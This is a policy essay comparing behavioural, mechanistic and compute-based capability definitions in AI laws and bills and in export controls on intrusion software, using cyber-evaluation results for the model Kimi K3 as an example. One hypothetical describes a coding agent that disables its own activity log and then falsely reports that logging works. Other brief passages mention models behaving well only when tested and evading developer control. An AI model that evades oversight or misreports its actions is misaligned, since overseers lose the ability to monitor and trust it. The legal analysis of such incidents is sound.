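# Behavioural and mechanistic definitions of capability in AI regulation

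## What a capability definition does, and the kinds available

A capability definition is the part of a law on artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out systems by what they can do. Legislators who want to put duties on the developers of powerful models, such as testing a model before release or reporting it to an agency, need a way to separate those models from ordinary software. The condition that brings a model or its developer under the duties is the trigger, and any number in the trigger is the limit (many statutes and papers call it a threshold). Capability definitions are hard to draft because nobody can observe an ability directly. A drafter has to name something observable that goes with the ability, and the options differ a good deal in what they cover and who can check them.

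A legislature might worry that Kimi K3, a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, could help someone break into computer networks. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the model's full weights, the learned numbers that make it up, by 27 July. After that, anyone with enough hardware could run the model outside the company's control. The legislature could identify K3 in three ways.

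A capability definition could be based on test results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, gave Kimi K3 a simulated corporate network to attack. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. In one attempt out of ten, K3 completed the whole attack within a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

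A law could define a capability by the model's inner workings. It could refer to the architecture, such as the mixture-of-experts network described in Moonshot AI's model card, which uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on any given token. Or it could refer to something less tangible, such as the model planning an intrusion before carrying it out.

Or it could go by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the developer spent on training. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per training token. For K3's predecessor, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, so

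6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

By the same arithmetic, K3 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, after training on about 16 trillion tokens, close to the number used for K2. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order.

### Behavioural, mechanistic and input definitions

A behavioural definition identifies a capability by what testers observe a system do under stated conditions. A mechanistic definition identifies it by how the system works inside, such as its architecture or supposed reasoning. An input definition uses what went into the system, such as training compute or cost, as a stand-in for capability.

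A compute limit is therefore neither behavioural nor mechanistic, though it is easy to take it for one or the other. Someone who knows that a developer spent 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model knows nothing yet about what the model does or how it does it. The figure describes a training run that is over. Its use in law rests on a correlation, namely that models with more training compute tend to be more capable. That makes it a proxy, a quantity that regulators measure because the thing they care about is hard to measure. (Parameter count is a different case. It is a property of the finished model, so a definition that relies on it is mechanistic, even if legislators choose it for much the same reason.)

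*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that a compute limit uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Such a limit can easily miss the models it was meant to cover, because developers can build highly capable models below it as training methods become more efficient. However, a regulator can measure compute, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. This is a considerable advantage for a law that governs development as well as release.

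Mechanistic definitions can rest on either architectural or cognitive claims. An engineer can check an architectural claim by inspection. For example, any competent engineer with the weights can confirm that K3 has 93 layers. Another architectural claim is that a system runs in a loop with access to tools, issuing a command, reading the result and issuing the next. Cognitive claims concern reasoning, planning, awareness or intent. An investigator has to infer these from the model's outputs, from the reasoning text it writes out or from experiments on its internal activity, and two competent investigators may disagree.

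Architectural claims are often irrelevant. The number of layers has no bearing on network intrusion. The loop with tools does, but it may not be part of the model. When CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tasks that required many successive actions, it supplied the loop itself, using a ready-made agent program. A trigger based on the loop would cover or miss the same weights depending on who had set them up.

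An intrusion does the same damage whether or not the model planned it in the psychological sense, so cognitive claims such as "the model plans attacks" are less relevant to regulation than they seem. The case for them is stronger when a model might behave well only because it is being tested. A regulator then cannot trust observed behaviour, and knowledge of the model's internal workings would be useful if anyone could obtain it reliably.

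### What it means for a model to be capable

A behavioural definition refers only to what people can observe, but the meaning of the word "capability" prevents it from avoiding these problems entirely.

One success is poor evidence of a capability. A program that output random characters would eventually write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without being capable of hacking. So success has to be reliable across a range of similar tasks. Even reliable success can mislead if the software flaws used in a test, and their published solutions, were in the model's training data. The model may reproduce those solutions and then fail on a network that nobody has written about.

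A model can fail a test and still have the capability being tested. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, whose results vary with the format of the prompt, the length of the context and the constraints on the output. Its example is a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can track another person's mistaken belief. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required form, yet still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations.

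Philosophers have long had the same problem with human abilities, and one of their answers, the conditional account, carries over well to AI. It holds that a system can do X if it would reliably succeed were it to try. "Trying" here means that aiming at X is the best explanation of the output, which need not imply a will. A tester can check this by varying the task. A model that is really attacking the network should change its approach if the tester moves the flaw to a different machine, but not if the tester only rewords the instructions. A model that is reciting will tend to fail the first check. It is enough for the conditional to hold under some arrangement of prompts, tools and settings.

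This matters most for refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and put filters around the models. On the conditional account, these measures mostly change how often a model tries, not what would happen if it did. That seems the right result for a law about cyberattacks, since users can often get round a refusal with a clever prompt or remove it with further training. UK AISI and CAISI took the same approach when they switched off the safeguards around the US models to measure the most those models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes a related distinction between capabilities and propensities. More of a capability always improves the chance of success, while a propensity can do harm by being too strong or too weak.

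Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. This known objection has little practical force for a model with public weights, because somebody can retrain the model. It has more force for a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

The reliability required depends on the harm. A one-in-ten success rate would be poor for a calculator, but it may be enough for an attacker who can run the model repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). However, real defenders would probably notice the failures, whereas the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Ten attempts also give only a rough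 estimate of the true rate, and a 95 per cent confidence interval around K3's result runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

So even a behavioural definition reaches beyond the behaviour that anyone has seen. That a model "can attack a corporate network" is a claim about networks, prompts and budgets that no tester tried. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that this holds for test scores generally: a score is evidence from which people infer a capability, and the inference already presupposes some theory of what being capable consists in. CAISI at least sets its theory out. It borrows from item response theory, a method of scoring exams, and gives each model a hidden capability level θ and each task a hidden difficulty δ. The chance of success is then

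p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so that a model whose level equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. With θ in hand, CAISI can predict results on tasks of known difficulty that the model never attempted, provided that a single scale of difficulty suits all models, which is a substantial assumption.

Measured capability also depends a good deal on which tasks are included. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months before it. On CAISI's own set, which includes non-public tests, it looked closer to US models released eight months before it. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on one benchmark to rule out errors in its own set-up, so most of the gap seems to come from the selection of tasks.

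A drafter cannot remove the inference but can fix its starting point. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an evaluation has to specify, including the exact system, its operational context (tools, settings, token budget), the task and the metric. The choice of metric alone determines whether a trigger covers K3. "Completes the simulated attack at least once in ten attempts" covers it, but "completes the attack in most attempts" and "reaches step 20 on average" do not. The choice of task matters as much. UK AISI built the 32-step attack because even expert-level hacking exercises test skills in isolation, while real intrusions chain dozens of steps together. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, solved 73 per cent of those expert exercises, but the version UK AISI first tested on the full attack completed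 it in only 3 of 10 attempts.

### Export control lists as a precedent

Governments have been writing definitions of this sort for goods for decades. A dual-use control list is a legal catalogue of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. A typical entry names an item, a performance parameter (a measurable quantity that separates controlled versions from uncontrolled ones) and a limit. An exporter whose product exceeds the limit may need a licence, which the government grants or refuses according to the destination, the buyer and the intended use. US controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, for instance, used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) as the parameter. This is a fair precedent because the officials who wrote that entry faced much the same problem as someone drafting an AI law today. They worried about uses they could not observe at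 the border, the same machine could serve a weapons laboratory or a weather office, and the industry kept making faster machines. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly, and that the MTOPS measure eventually became obsolete.

The comparison is weak in one important respect, because models are less stable than machine tools or chips. An engineer can measure the physical properties of a tool or chip on a bench and get nearly the same reading from every unit, before and after the sale. A later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed the 32-step attack in 6 attempts out of 10, double the earlier figure, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. People other than the developer can also alter a model. By 28 August 2026, about a month after the promised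 date for K3's weights, Applied Compute had trained a coding agent on top of K3 and was offering customers the means to retrain the model themselves, according to its own account in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026).

Hardware can change too, since buyers can link computers together, but models are routinely altered. A drafter therefore has to decide whether the trigger refers to the model as supplied or to its attainable performance, meaning what it could do after foreseeable changes by its user. The compute used in the original training run is the only quantity here that stays fixed, which may be part of its appeal to legislators.

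### How to judge a definition

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and good legislative practice. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the purpose of the rule, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. It is precise if people can determine clearly whether a case falls under it; in the United States, courts can strike down a statute that leaves people guessing. It is practicable if people can make that determination with little effort, using information they typically have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett adds that people without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to apply the definition.

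Schuett rates definitions by capability well on practicability, because the law already defines some capabilities, such as making decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. He also rates them well on precision, but his example is an easy case, because a system either can manipulate its physical surroundings or cannot. Skill at cyberattacks comes in degrees, and two officials could interpret K3's single success in ten differently. *Legal Considerations* is less optimistic, saying that capabilities are far harder to measure accurately than compute. The two assessments are compatible if precision comes from the stated test and limit rather than from the word "capability". Schuett is more critical of the definitions' coverage. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate their surroundings, but only the robot poses much of a risk, so he recommends combining a capability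 with other elements, such as how people use the system.

A numerical limit is least likely to meet the requirement of flexibility. In June 2026 the most cyber-capable model with open weights was GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average; K3 reached step 17 a month later. A drafter who sets a number in a field moving this fast should expect it to need changing, so the practical test is who may change it and how long that takes. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but a US agency following the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure still needs several months to several years.

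## What current AI laws and bills define

The European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for developers of the most advanced AI models, and three proposals in Congress would add federal rules. The state laws mostly require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

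These laws define what they cover in stages. One definition covers artificial intelligence, another covers general-purpose models, and a third separates the most advanced of those models from the rest. The American laws then divide developers by size, and a list of incidents sets out which events developers must report. The same word can matter a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at another.

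Most of the elements are inputs, behaviour, architectural claims or cognitive claims. A fifth kind, developer size, describes the company rather than the model. A useful question about each element is whether a judge could apply it from conduct alone, meaning from what the system did in use or in a test, without the developer's records or expert evidence about the model's internal workings.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

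The American definitions come from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined "dual-use foundation model" twice, and *Legal Considerations* reproduces both versions.

The first version listed conditions that a model had to meet all at once. Two concerned training inputs. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data. An architectural condition required at least tens of billions of parameters, and a behavioural one required the model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. The most demanding condition was that the model show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts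 to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through "deception or obfuscation".

That last condition also covered a model that someone could easily modify to perform at such a level, so it included attainable as well as current performance. Technical safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A court could have applied much of this definition by looking at a model's behaviour, but only after someone had chosen the tests, because the order named no task, score or success rate. The example about deception would have been harder to apply. A court can recognise obfuscation from the output, because code can be seen to be disguised whoever wrote it, but deception in the ordinary sense also involves an aim to mislead.

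The second version was temporary. It applied the order's reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences, until the Department of Commerce wrote the technical conditions that the order required. A developer could apply this version using its own training records. Later American laws adopted it instead of the behavioural definition.

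California's legislature came close to combining the two in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 defined a "covered model" as one trained using either more than 10²⁶ operations or enough compute that a person could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to, or better than, a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as measured by commonly used benchmarks. The second criterion was meant to keep covering capable models as developers learned to build them with less compute.

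The second route would have been awkward to apply. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, reports that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations. So at the end of 2024 there was no such released model to compare against. A court would have had to estimate how well one would have scored, then decide what a reasonable developer would have expected of the new model. Although the clause was meant to be behavioural, a court could not have applied it by observing the new model's behaviour alone.

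After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance route and added a cost floor. In the final version a model was covered only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A further clause covered models that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The performance route had widened the definition, while the cost floor narrowed it. The floor made no difference at 2024 prices, but its effect would have grown as computing became cheaper. The two limits coincide when a dollar buys

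10²⁶ ÷ 10⁸ = 10¹⁸ operations.

If a dollar later bought ten times as much compute, a developer could use almost 10²⁷ operations and still fall below the cost floor. Cost is an input, like compute, so the final bill no longer used any behavioural criterion to separate advanced models from others.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model cannot qualify through its performance, and the definition sets no minimum training cost. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

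Adaptability is the only behavioural element here, and any modern language model has it. The compute limit almost entirely determines which models qualify, and revenue then determines which companies do. Neither test concerns behaviour, though a judge could settle both from a developer's training logs and accounts.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a more elaborate definition, with the same compute limit, a $100 million floor on compute cost, and a clause on distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one). In March 2026 New York removed the floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's language. Removing the floor widens the law, though probably by little for now, since training on that scale is still expensive. Removing the distillation clause narrows it. If a developer uses a frontier model's outputs to train a smaller one with only 10²⁴ operations,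 the smaller model now falls outside the definition, even if it performs almost as well. The old clause was no more behavioural than the compute limit, because it depended on where the training data came from, but it did cover capable smaller models trained this way.

Illinois adopted matching language in SB 315, so the three states share a trigger. This is convenient for developers, but all three states would miss the same models.

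The size test also has a gap, because a company that spends billions of dollars training models for its own use and sells nothing has no revenue to count. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the implementation questions California still faces.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that was 269 pages long according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its definition of a frontier model matched California's. In July they followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that covers only frontier models. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

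The July text repeats California's three-part definition of a foundation model and its compute threshold. The printed bill gives the threshold as "10✖26" operations, literally 260, but the drafters must have meant 10²⁶. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. The official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it.

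The bill divides companies into finer categories than California does. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test covers everything the company and its affiliates spent on AI, so it measures the company rather than the inputs to any one model. Since a developer must meet both tests, a company with no sales is also excluded here.

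Capability becomes relevant under the FRONTIER Act only after the trigger is met. A large developer would then have to publish a framework that identifies the "risk thresholds" it uses to assess whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assess each model against them. Very large developers would also undergo review by independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and metrics. Developers and their assessors would therefore write most of the behavioural definitions. One advantage is that they could change a test without an act of Congress. But a court asked whether a model had a dangerous capability would find no answer in the statute, and two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

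The bill defines catastrophic risk largely by outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of event, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. These events are mostly behavioural, and a court could judge many of them from conduct after the event. Before any harm has occurred, the court would need evidence about what the model was likely to do.

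Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of the new version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not formally joined the bill by 4 December. That day, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted it as one of three serious federal proposals, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

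Hashim and colleagues compare the powers these proposals would create, but not how each defines the models it covers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a programme of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model is released. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies and hold models to government safety standards, so a public body would have to decide what counts as a dangerous result. It would also let CAISI limit how fast developers increase capabilities or what inputs they use in development. Records are enough to check a limit on inputs, but a limit on capability growth needs a behavioural measure with scores that are comparable across successive models, which a trigger with a single pass mark does not require.

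None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The July bill would have done so to a considerable extent, by banning new substantive state obligations about catastrophic risk from frontier AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If Congress passed one of the current proposals unchanged, developers might well have to apply a federal definition alongside the state ones.

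### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. It is the only one of the enacted laws that can place a model in the most heavily regulated class because of its capabilities.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by behaviour, as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical feature. Article 51 identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which carry extra duties. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators are to assess with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also decide that a model belongs to the class because it has equivalent capabilities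 or impact.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is relative and sets no fixed score. A court could apply it based on a model's behaviour if it had results for that model and the leading models on the same tests. The parties would probably argue about which tests to use, as DeepSeek's and CAISI's differing results for V4 Pro suggest.

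The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can rebut this by showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. Below the threshold, the Commission has to show that the model has high-impact capabilities, so the amount of training compute determines who must produce the evidence. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, notes that the New York and California laws have no explicit route of this kind for models below their limits.

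If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as its predecessor, the model would fall just under the European limit and far below the American one. California's law would then not treat K3 as a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities. The Commission could still designate it, but Moonshot AI could reasonably object that K3 fell well short of the leading US models in the simulated network attack and so, on that evidence, does not match the most advanced models. However, K3 did complete the attack once. A relative standard identifies the leading group, and a model just behind that group may still be able to do serious damage. A model could also drop out of the class as its rivals improve, without becoming any safer.

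The Commission has some room to deal with this, because its decisions rest on the wider criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

- the number of parameters, which is architectural;
- the quality or size of the data set, which is an input;
- the amount of training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy, also inputs;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, which are architectural, though a user can observe most of them;
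- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, which are behavioural, with the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access among the things to consider;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The last two criteria fit none of the main kinds well. They measure the size of the model's market, so they are closest to the size tests in the American laws. The Annex gives the criteria no weights, so the Commission would have to judge a model that had modest scores and many users, or the reverse. This makes the list flexible but the result hard for a developer to predict.

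### "Infers", "autonomy" and "deceptive techniques"

These laws rarely use mechanistic words to pick out advanced models, but they do use them in their definitions of AI itself and in their lists of incidents.

Article 3 of the EU Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". SB 53 defines an AI model in similar words. The FRONTIER Act uses the definition in a 2020 federal law, under which AI systems "perceive" environments, "abstract" those perceptions into models and use "model inference" to formulate options.

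In the EU Act, "infers" describes a system's architecture more than its cognition, because the Act's twelfth recital (part of its explanatory preamble) contrasts inference with rules that people alone have defined for carrying out operations automatically. For example, two programs that assess loan applications might reach the same decision in every case, even though programmers wrote the first program's rules by hand and the second learned its rules from past loans. Only the second clearly infers in the Act's sense. An engineer could tell the two apart by examining how they were built, but not by watching what they decide.

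The same recital explains "autonomy", which is easier to assess, as some degree of independence from human involvement. An observer can usually see whether a person has to approve each step, so a system's behaviour is good evidence of its autonomy, although the answer may change when a user sets the system up differently. Because the definition requires only "varying levels" of autonomy, this requirement can exclude very few systems.

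These words hardly matter in the American frontier laws, since nobody is likely to argue that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is not AI. They matter more in the EU Act, because its rules on ordinary high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, also apply only to systems that "infer". Cases like the loan example could therefore lead to real disputes.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The July FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause. Both clauses exclude behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and apply only if the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

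A coding agent might run a command that stops its own activity log, then tell its supervisor that logging is working normally. A judge could establish from conduct alone that the log stopped, that the report was false and that nobody was running a test. It would be harder to establish that the agent was trying to hide something, because it might have misread an error message. If "deceptive" means likely to mislead, as in US consumer protection law, where regulators need not prove intent, conduct is enough. If it implies an aim, the clause contains a cognitive claim. The texts do not define which meaning applies, though a redraft could. For now, the developer has to decide because it must file the report.

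The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk has a less obvious cognitive element. The events it lists include conduct without meaningful human oversight that would constitute murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual committed it. Those crimes generally require a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, as well as an act. A court would have to either ignore the mental element or find some equivalent in the model. It might infer intent from the model's behaviour, as juries do with people, but juries draw on a shared understanding of human motives that may not apply to models.

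### The elements sorted

The table covers the enacted laws, the July text of the FRONTIER Act and the earlier American definitions. New York and Illinois share California's row because they adopted its trigger. The incident clause in that row is from SB 53.

| Law or bill | Input | Behaviour | Architecture | Cognitive claim | Size | What conduct alone could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP presumption; data; compute | Wide range of tasks; capabilities that match the most advanced models; benchmarks | Parameters; types of input and output; tools; autonomy | "Infers", though architectural in use | Business users; end users | Capabilities, if the tests are agreed; most of autonomy |
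| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Broad data; more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Adaptable to many tasks | "Autonomy" | "Infer"; "deceptive techniques" (incidents) | Revenue | Adaptability; part of the incident clause |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (since revised) | Broad data; more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Adaptable to many tasks; cyberattack or evasion of control (risks) | None in the trigger | "Perceive"; "deceptive techniques" (incidents); crimes that require intent (risks) | Revenue and AI spending | Adaptability; many harmful events, once they have happened |
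| Executive Order 14110, first definition (revoked) | Broad data; self-supervision | High performance at dangerous tasks | Tens of billions of parameters | "Deception", as an example | None | Performance, if the tests are agreed |
| Executive Order 14110, stopgap (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological data | None | None | None | None | Nothing |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Expected performance similar to a 2024 model above 10²⁶ FLOP | None | None | None | Little, since the test is an expectation |
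| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; lower figures for fine-tuning | None | None | None | None | Nothing |

This section covers nine definitions of an advanced model, counting the three states separately. Eight include a compute threshold, and under six of those a model below the threshold cannot qualify on performance. A model can qualify on performance under only three of the nine: the EU Act, the first definition in the executive order and the May 2024 version of SB 1047. Of these three, only the EU Act is in force.

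None of the nine definitions regulates a model as advanced because of its architecture alone. The executive order required a minimum number of parameters in addition to its other criteria, and the EU Act treats parameters as one of seven considerations. No definition depends on whether a model runs in a loop with access to tools, although such a loop determines much of what a model can do in practice. No definition makes a claim about a model's cognition a condition for regulating it as advanced, though the executive order came closest by listing deception as one example of a dangerous task.

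Legislators' preference for inputs is understandable if they wanted a test that courts could apply. In most cases, a judge can decide whether a model exceeded a compute limit from its training records, without hearing evidence on what the model can do. The model's behaviour would not help settle the matter. However, outside the EU, the enacted laws leave the question of what a model can do to frameworks that developers write for themselves.

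## Export controls that defined technology by how it works

No AI law in force treats a model as advanced because of its architecture alone, but some export controls rely on how a product works. Most control-list entries set a performance threshold. A few specify a mechanism instead, including those on software for breaking into computers, software that searches satellite images, and computers of unusual design.

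### The definition of intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. They adopt changes by consensus each December, and each state then writes them into its own law. In December 2013 they added controls meant to keep commercial spyware away from governments that might use it against dissidents. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the wording had to be wide enough to cover the targeted products and their variants, but specific enough to exclude other software.

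The controls depend on a new term, "intrusion software". The full definition appears in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls. Software must meet both parts of the definition.

The first part requires that the software be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The notes give three examples of countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a processor from running instructions stored in memory meant for data. Address space layout randomisation loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Sandboxing restricts what a program can reach.

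The second part of the definition requires the software to extract data, alter system or user data, or perform "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the program runs instructions from outside. The execution path is the order in which a processor carries out a program's instructions. An attacker might send a messaging app a malformed picture that overwrites the address of the app's next instruction, so that the app jumps to instructions hidden in the picture. On a modern phone this usually works only if the attacker has also bypassed the randomisation, and the attack code then meets both parts of the definition.

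The definition therefore combines behaviour (extracting data), mechanism (changing an execution path) and the maker's purpose ("specially designed").

The lists control products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to curb trade in the systems that spread and run intrusion software without restricting exploits or rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence), because security researchers exchange these for legitimate reasons.

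### Ordinary tools that fit the definition

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition also described techniques programmers use every day. Their most convincing example is hot-patching, or repairing a program while it runs, which engineers do on servers that have to stay on around the clock. A patching tool does much the same things as an attacker, in the same order. It first scans the computer's memory to find the part that needs repair. Randomisation had hidden that location, so the tool has arguably defeated a protective countermeasure. It then diverts the program from the faulty instructions to new ones from outside, which changes the execution path.

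Bratus and colleagues make a similar case about Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites the code of chosen functions in memory to intercept calls to them. Developers use it to debug, monitor and patch software, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering how Windows ran. Firefox had more than ten thousand add-ons, which mix outside instructions into the browser's own.

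Some of these examples are weaker than others. The first part of the definition would probably exclude an add-on, which uses an interface that the browser's makers built for it and so has no countermeasure to defeat. It might also exclude Detours, since Microsoft did not design it for evasion. It is harder to argue that the definition excludes hot-patching.

The definition exempted some products, including debuggers, reverse engineering tools and hypervisors, which run virtual machines. Bratus and colleagues objected that the exemptions named finished products, while the definition described operations inside products. A debugger contains a component that inserts breakpoints, which interrupt a program and hand control to the person examining it. If a developer released that component alone, without a graphical interface, a judge might decide that it was not a debugger and therefore not exempt.

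The 2013 text left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, but this did not help researchers much, because they increasingly write programs that generate exploits automatically. A researcher could send an exploit to a colleague abroad, but might need a licence to send the tool that generated it. Researchers use these tools for defence. Most of the many bugs in a large program are harmless, and a working exploit proves that a particular bug is dangerous and needs fixing first.

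Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s intent fallacy*, argued that nobody can determine a program's "standard execution path" from its code. The standard path can only be the one that the programmers intended, and code does not record intentions. The definition therefore depends on intent, which its drafters had wanted to avoid judging by describing a technical capability. An inspector cannot take the most frequent path as the standard one either, because programs contain legitimate features that people rarely use. Bratus's example is Shellshock, a vulnerability that came from a nearly forgotten feature. In some such cases the developers said only after 20 years that they had never meant the software to work that way.

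The clause therefore depends on what the programmer of the software under attack intended, not what the maker of the intrusion software intended, even though it looks like a claim about architecture. Bratus probably overstates the practical difficulty, since nobody intends a messaging app to run instructions hidden in a picture, and a court could say so. But new and subtle cases are doubtful, and those are the ones security researchers work on.

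### The US proposal of 2015 and the later revisions

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to adopt the Wassenaar text in US law. It said the controls would cover proprietary research on vulnerabilities and network penetration testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own defences. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, and the bureau would normally refuse one for products that supported rootkits or zero-day exploits, which use a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. It admitted that it did not know what impact the rule would have.

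The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) identifies three main objections in the almost 300 comments received: the entries covered more than intended and described the target inaccurately, the licensing burden would fall on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple security research. The bureau had published answers to common questions, but Bratus (2015) wrote in his comment that these fixed neither the breadth nor the ambiguity of the entries. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, told The Christian Science Monitor that export regulations do not usually cause this much confusion.

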